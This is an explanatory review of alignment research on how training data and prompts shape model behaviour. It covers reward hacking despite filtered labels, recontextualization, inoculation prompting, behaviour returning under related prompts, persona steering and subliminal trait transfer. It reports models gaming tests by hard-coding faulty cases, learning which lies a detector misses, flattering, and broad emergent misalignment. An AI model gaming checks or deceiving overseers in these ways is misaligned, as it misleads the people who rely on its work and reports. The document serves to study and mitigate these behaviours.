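In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass every test only by adding a special case for that input. They counted any such special case as gaming the tests.

To generate solutions, the researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message, to tell the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases. They also threatened to withhold the reward otherwise. Under this prompt, the model gamed the tests in 28 percent of its solutions. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, picked an honest one if there was one, and used a language model as a judge to catch any remaining special cases. They also checked many solutions by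 hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed, which left 146.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, either keeping the system prompt in the training data or deleting it, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model gamed the tests less than before when the prompt was kept, but significantly more when it was deleted, even though every solution it had learned from was honest. With the prompt deleted, it gamed them nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only gamed solutions. That gap is small partly because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for gaming, and such a prompt can itself limit what the model learns.

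### Three explanations

The researchers' main explanation is the reasoning that the model writes before its program. The filter checked only the program. According to a judge, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts. In 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it noticed that one was wrong. In one text, the model considers adding a condition to satisfy a faulty test, then writes the correct function anyway.

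A small calculation shows how this could raise gaming. Suppose the model's reasoning dwells on the tests in 10 percent of its attempts without the prompt and in 56 percent with it. Half of the attempts with such reasoning end in gaming, and none of the others do. The gaming rate is then 5 percent without the prompt and 28 percent with it. Out of 100 prompted attempts, the filter removes the 28 that end in gaming. Of the 72 left, 28, or 39 percent, still contain reasoning that dwells on the tests. If the trained model reasons this way equally often and nothing else changes, it games the tests in 19 percent of its attempts.

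Training also teaches the model that reasoning about the tests ends in an honest program, which reduces gaming. This would cancel the increase only if the chance that such reasoning ends in gaming fell from 50 percent to below 13 percent. But if a model already reasons about the tests in 80 percent of its attempts, learning to do so in only 39 percent makes it game less. Training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions produced both outcomes. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before training. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it.

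A reader of the post suggested that the filter might have changed which problems remained. On a problem that is hard to game, the most a test-focused model can do may be to discuss the tests and then ignore them. If the filter drops problems that are easy to game, mostly these cases are left. But this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model produced ten solutions per problem. Even if it games a problem 70 percent of the time, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten solutions is honest.

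The remaining possibility is that the prompt left statistical traces in the text that no reader would notice, as in the experiments on subliminal learning described below. Such traces mostly affect models that share the generating model's starting weights, so training different models on the same solutions helps separate the effects of hidden traces from those of visible content. The effect also appeared in the other models, so the researchers concluded that it was not purely subliminal, although hidden traces may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest. A model from another company would have been a clearer test.

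No control experiment separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the programs. Several readers proposed training on the programs alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. If gaming still rose, the first explanation would be wrong. Mistakes by the judge are an unlikely cause, because the effect also appeared in a version that needed no judge, where the model was given an honest program and a dishonest one and chose between them.

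### Using the effect on purpose

Without the filter, this procedure is an established technique called *context distillation*. The developer generates text under an instruction, deletes the instruction and trains the model on the text, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were always there. Developers have used it to improve reasoning, to give models a helpful and harmless persona, and as part of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules. In these cases the developer wants the bias of the uncorrected update, and an importance weight would remove it.

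Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the contrast between the prompts. They generated attempts under a neutral prompt or one that discourages misconduct, then trained the model on those attempts under a more permissive prompt. They left the flawed reward unchanged.

Simple arithmetic with odds shows why the contrast should matter. Let the generation prompt multiply the odds of some misconduct by G, let the reward or filter multiply them by S, and let the training prompt multiply them by T. If training succeeds completely, the odds under the training prompt change from T times the original odds to G·S times. If the same relative change carries over to a neutral prompt, then

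new odds = old odds × G·S / T

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of neutral attempts, a flawed reward triples the odds, and each prompt either multiplies or divides them by 5.

| Prompt for generation | Prompt for training | Misconduct afterwards, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 25% |
| Encouraging | Encouraging | 25% |
| Discouraging | Neutral | 6% |
| Neutral | Encouraging | 6% |
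| Discouraging | Encouraging | 1% |
| Encouraging | Neutral | 63% |

The last row shows the perfect-labels experiment with a flawed reward in place of the filter. In the earlier calculation, the prompt multiplied the odds of test-minded reasoning by 11.5 and the filter only halved them, so its share rose from 10 to 39 percent.

The results of the first experiment matched the main prediction. Azarbal and colleagues used tasks with a crude, openly stated scoring rule, such as a count of keywords. They drew 50 answers per task from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. Gaming increased whenever they used the same prompt for generation and training, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraging or discouraging. It decreased only when the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt. The table compares ordinary training with recontextualized training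 in this experiment and the three that followed.

| What the reward gets wrong | Model and method | Ordinary training | Recontextualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude scoring rules | GPT-4.1-mini, best-of-50 | Gaming score rises | Falls by 0.34 on a 10-point scale |
| One wrong test | GPT-4.1-mini, best-of-n | Up to about 33% gamed | About 11% gamed |
| A weak lie detector | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Deception up by as much as 48.6 points | Down by 1.7 points |
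| Flattery earns reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, three rounds of selection | True reward about 15.5 | About 16.5 |

For the recontextualized figures in the first two rows, the researchers generated samples under a discouraging prompt and trained on them under an encouraging one. For the lie detector, they generated samples under "be honest" and trained on them under a neutral prompt.

The lie detector caught 70 percent of deceptive answers. A lie that escaped scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A random lie scored −0.1 on average, so lying scored higher than telling the truth only if the model learned which lies the detector missed. The model did learn this under ordinary GRPO training. A stronger KL penalty could prevent it, but the model then improved less at the task. Recontextualized training produced both low deception and the highest true reward.

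The wording of the permissive prompt matters too. Irrelevant prompts did not help on the crude scoring rules, and a general request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the particular trick. So a developer may not need to foresee every flaw in the reward.

With GRPO, part of the benefit may come from clipping, which limits how far the model moves when swapping the prompt makes the samples off-policy. Even random instructions could reduce deception this way, although instructions with a relevant meaning worked better. The lie-detector result is therefore weaker evidence for the contrast between prompts than the fine-tuning results are.

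Recontextualization has drawbacks. When the detector caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training lowered deception from 11.2 to 4.4 percent and gave a true reward of 1.90, while recontextualized training lowered deception only to 6.0 percent and gave a true reward of 1.71. Instruction following also got somewhat worse in two of the settings. The model may have learned to ignore prompts from the training data, since at the start of the lie-detector run every training prompt said to lie but only a quarter of the answers were lies. It also becomes harder to get the model to misbehave on request, which is a problem for anyone who needs examples of misconduct to test a safeguard.

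A reader of the post proposed changing the task instead of the prompt. The developer would generate solutions in an environment without loopholes, add a loophole, and then train the model to give the same solutions there. This would address models that cheat because they notice an opportunity. However, the loophole would have to be realistic and tempting, and building such environments takes more work than adding a sentence to a prompt.

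### Inoculation

Often a developer can't choose how the training data are produced, because the data already exist and contain unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation prompting* changes only the training prompt. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

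Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered everything that way. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones had the instruction in their prompts. The model then answered new questions in French.

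More serious uses concern *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this spread for three data sets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the data sets contained only odd tastes in art and music, which are not harmful in themselves.

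Wichers and colleagues tested four narrower problems: hard-coded solutions to programming tasks, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with a user's wrong answer, and rude replies to forum posts. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four and largely preserved the skill the data were meant to teach. With two of the four prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on hard-coded solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The hard-coded examples probably still taught it syntax and how to follow instructions.

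### Why inoculation might work

Both groups propose similar hypotheses, that a model has less need to change its defaults if something in the training context already accounts for a behaviour. For example, if an answer begins with a Spanish word and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the gradient pushes the word's score up with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. In the odds formula, the instruction supplies a large T, which leaves little for training to add.

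Several findings support the hypothesis. The instruction has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code did not help. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four comparisons where they could measure one.

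Tan and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with invented characters. They first taught a Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, and the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The prompt could not have had that effect without the association from the first round of training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

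Other results fit this explanation poorly. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen model hard-code its solutions, yet they inoculated it. An example of a hard-coded solution drew no hard-coding from a Mixtral model but was among the better inoculations. In the experiment on agreeing with users, three prompts drew out a lot of agreement but did little to stop the model from learning it. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". How strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour is therefore a useful guide for choosing one, but it evidently doesn't fully explain how inoculation works.

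The hypothesis also doesn't settle what the model learns. The model might change less overall, or it might learn the behaviour fully but tie it to the prompt, so that the behaviour is absent in ordinary use but can still be triggered. The controls show that not just any distinctive sentence works, because irrelevant prompts would then work as well as relevant ones. They don't rule out that a model ties a behaviour most easily to a sentence that describes it.

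### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) showed that inoculated models can pass standard tests and still misbehave under prompts that resemble the inoculation, including harmless ones and some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already found that a prompt about writing secure code brought back broad misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts restore more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This would explain why the opposite instruction can trigger the behaviour, since "secure code" and "insecure code" are about the same subject.

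The odds formula assumed that a change under one prompt carries over equally to all others, and these results show where that assumption fails. A test with a neutral prompt measures the model's behaviour only under that prompt, so a developer has to try a range of related prompts to find out what the model has learned.

One proposed remedy also swaps prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) collects an inoculated model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt is restored. The researchers also test the model on paraphrases and other related prompts, since it could learn to ignore the exact phrase and still react to similar ones.

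*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studies data in which only some examples contain the unwanted behaviour. It adds the eliciting prompt only to those examples, which requires a filter to find them. When the filter missed some, the behaviour leaked into ordinary use more at every error rate tested. When it wrongly marked clean examples, leakage fell in three of six setups and the effect was unclear in the rest. To limit leakage, a developer choosing the filter's threshold should therefore worry more about missed examples than wrongly marked ones.

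Some traits are hard to elicit with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to elicit misaligned answers from models before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten variants and kept the best, which asked for "a villainous and wicked advisor". They propose using adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, instead of prompts.

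Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation also becomes less effective when training lasts longer, perhaps because the model stops understanding the instruction as it did at the start. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Training on clean data with an inoculation prompt did not significantly harm the skills they measured, but in one of two tests the model became worse at following instructions.

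*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, found that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat in training. If the same permissive prompt is present during generation and training, G and T cancel, so the formula predicts no reduction in the cheating itself. Azarbal and colleagues saw gaming rise when they used an encouraging prompt for both. The benefit in Anthropic's case must come from what the cheating implies about the model, because training it to cheat with permission is less likely to make it cheat without permission.

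### Steering the activations during training

*Preventative steering*, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025), induces a behaviour by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. The developer adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't.

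Suppose the training data would shift the model by 2 units in the direction of flattery. If the added vector supplies 1.5 units, the weights have to learn only the remaining 0.5, which is the only shift left when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 3 units, the weights learn −1 to compensate, and without the vector the model flatters people less than it did originally. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows why the vector's strength has to be chosen carefully.

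Preventative steering doesn't depend on whether the model obeys an instruction, and it leaves no phrase that a user could type by accident, but its possible side effects are less familiar. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits them by training models with vectors for flattery and for made-up facts at strengths from 0 to 3. At every strength, it measures the trait, general knowledge, coherence, and compliance with harmful requests unrelated to the trait. This last check is necessary because a vector for one trait may overlap with others, in which case training adjusts the weights to compensate for those too.

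### Traits in text that doesn't mention them

In all these experiments, a reader could find at least some connection between the training text and the behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues removed that connection in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

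Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. The teacher's system prompt shifts its activations by roughly a constant vector, and fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, students still learned the preference. In the student, undoing the change along its learned vector removed more than half of the preference.

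A calculation for the last layer of a network suggests how lists of numbers can carry a love of owls. Let the steering vector v raise the score of each token a by u_a, and let p_a be the student's probability for that token. For a small vector, the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's by about p_a(u_a − ū), where ū is the average of u_a under p. Training pushes the student's activation along the output weights of the tokens that the teacher favours. The component of this push in the direction of v is

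Σ p_a (u_a − ū) u_a = Var(u)

Because a variance is never negative, the average push has a positive component along v whatever the text is about, unless v raises all the likely tokens equally. If v also makes the model prefer owls in conversation, the student learns that preference from training on the numbers.

In a student with different weights, the vector v′ that produces a love of owls raises the scores by different amounts, u′_a. The component along v′ is then the covariance of u and u′, which can be zero or negative. In a similar measurement by Blank and colleagues, steering a Qwen model toward a trait helped it predict numbers from a Qwen teacher with that trait, but steering an OLMo model toward the same trait made it worse at predicting those numbers.

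They also replaced the system prompt with arbitrary vectors. Students learned even random vectors, but their visible behaviour changed only if the vector had a meaning for the model. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference for the same animals that a vector could make the model prefer, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For four of the animals, no vector could induce a preference, and no student learned one.

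A filter is unlikely to stop this kind of transfer, since the samples contain nothing for it to detect. But according to earlier work summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens, and masking those positions in the loss mostly removes the effect. Finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes pick up a trait similar to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a test for the original trait can miss the change.

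### How much the shared starting model matters

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, whose size depends on its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one case, a Qwen student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, 13.0 percent with an empty prompt and 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual one. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. As with inoculated behaviour, a test under one prompt can therefore miss a subliminal trait that is strong under another.

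Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They saw transfer in language models of 160 million parameters when they trained all the weights, and with a plain optimizer that Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. They also found much weaker transfer between models that did not share a starting point. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those students only.

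| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These models are tiny by current standards and were not trained as chat assistants, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even made-up lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in these models, compared with 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models.

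These results make the perfect-labels experiment's control with other models less conclusive, because hidden traces can cross between models. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered ordinary prose. Such prose is more like the reasoning in that experiment than lists of numbers are. The effect appeared in every model, though, and visible talk of passing tests is a simpler explanation for that than hidden traces.

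Inoculation may also help against subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues report early signs that a trait transfers less when the student's training prompt names it, as one would expect if the prompt supplies the vector that the student would otherwise learn. Developers can use this method only for traits they already know about.

A trait can also pass to a model that writes all of its own training text. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues let the student write ordinary prose and trained it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The preference transferred in fewer training steps than it did through numbers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden trait scores the student's answers, and GRPO trains the student on those scores alone. The trait's contribution to the score is 10 to 100 times smaller than the part that any judge would give. Across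 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and trait, some students acquired the trait, but many results were inconclusive, and a trait that transferred to one student sometimes failed to transfer to another. In both experiments the trait enters through the training signal, so correcting the sampler could not remove it.
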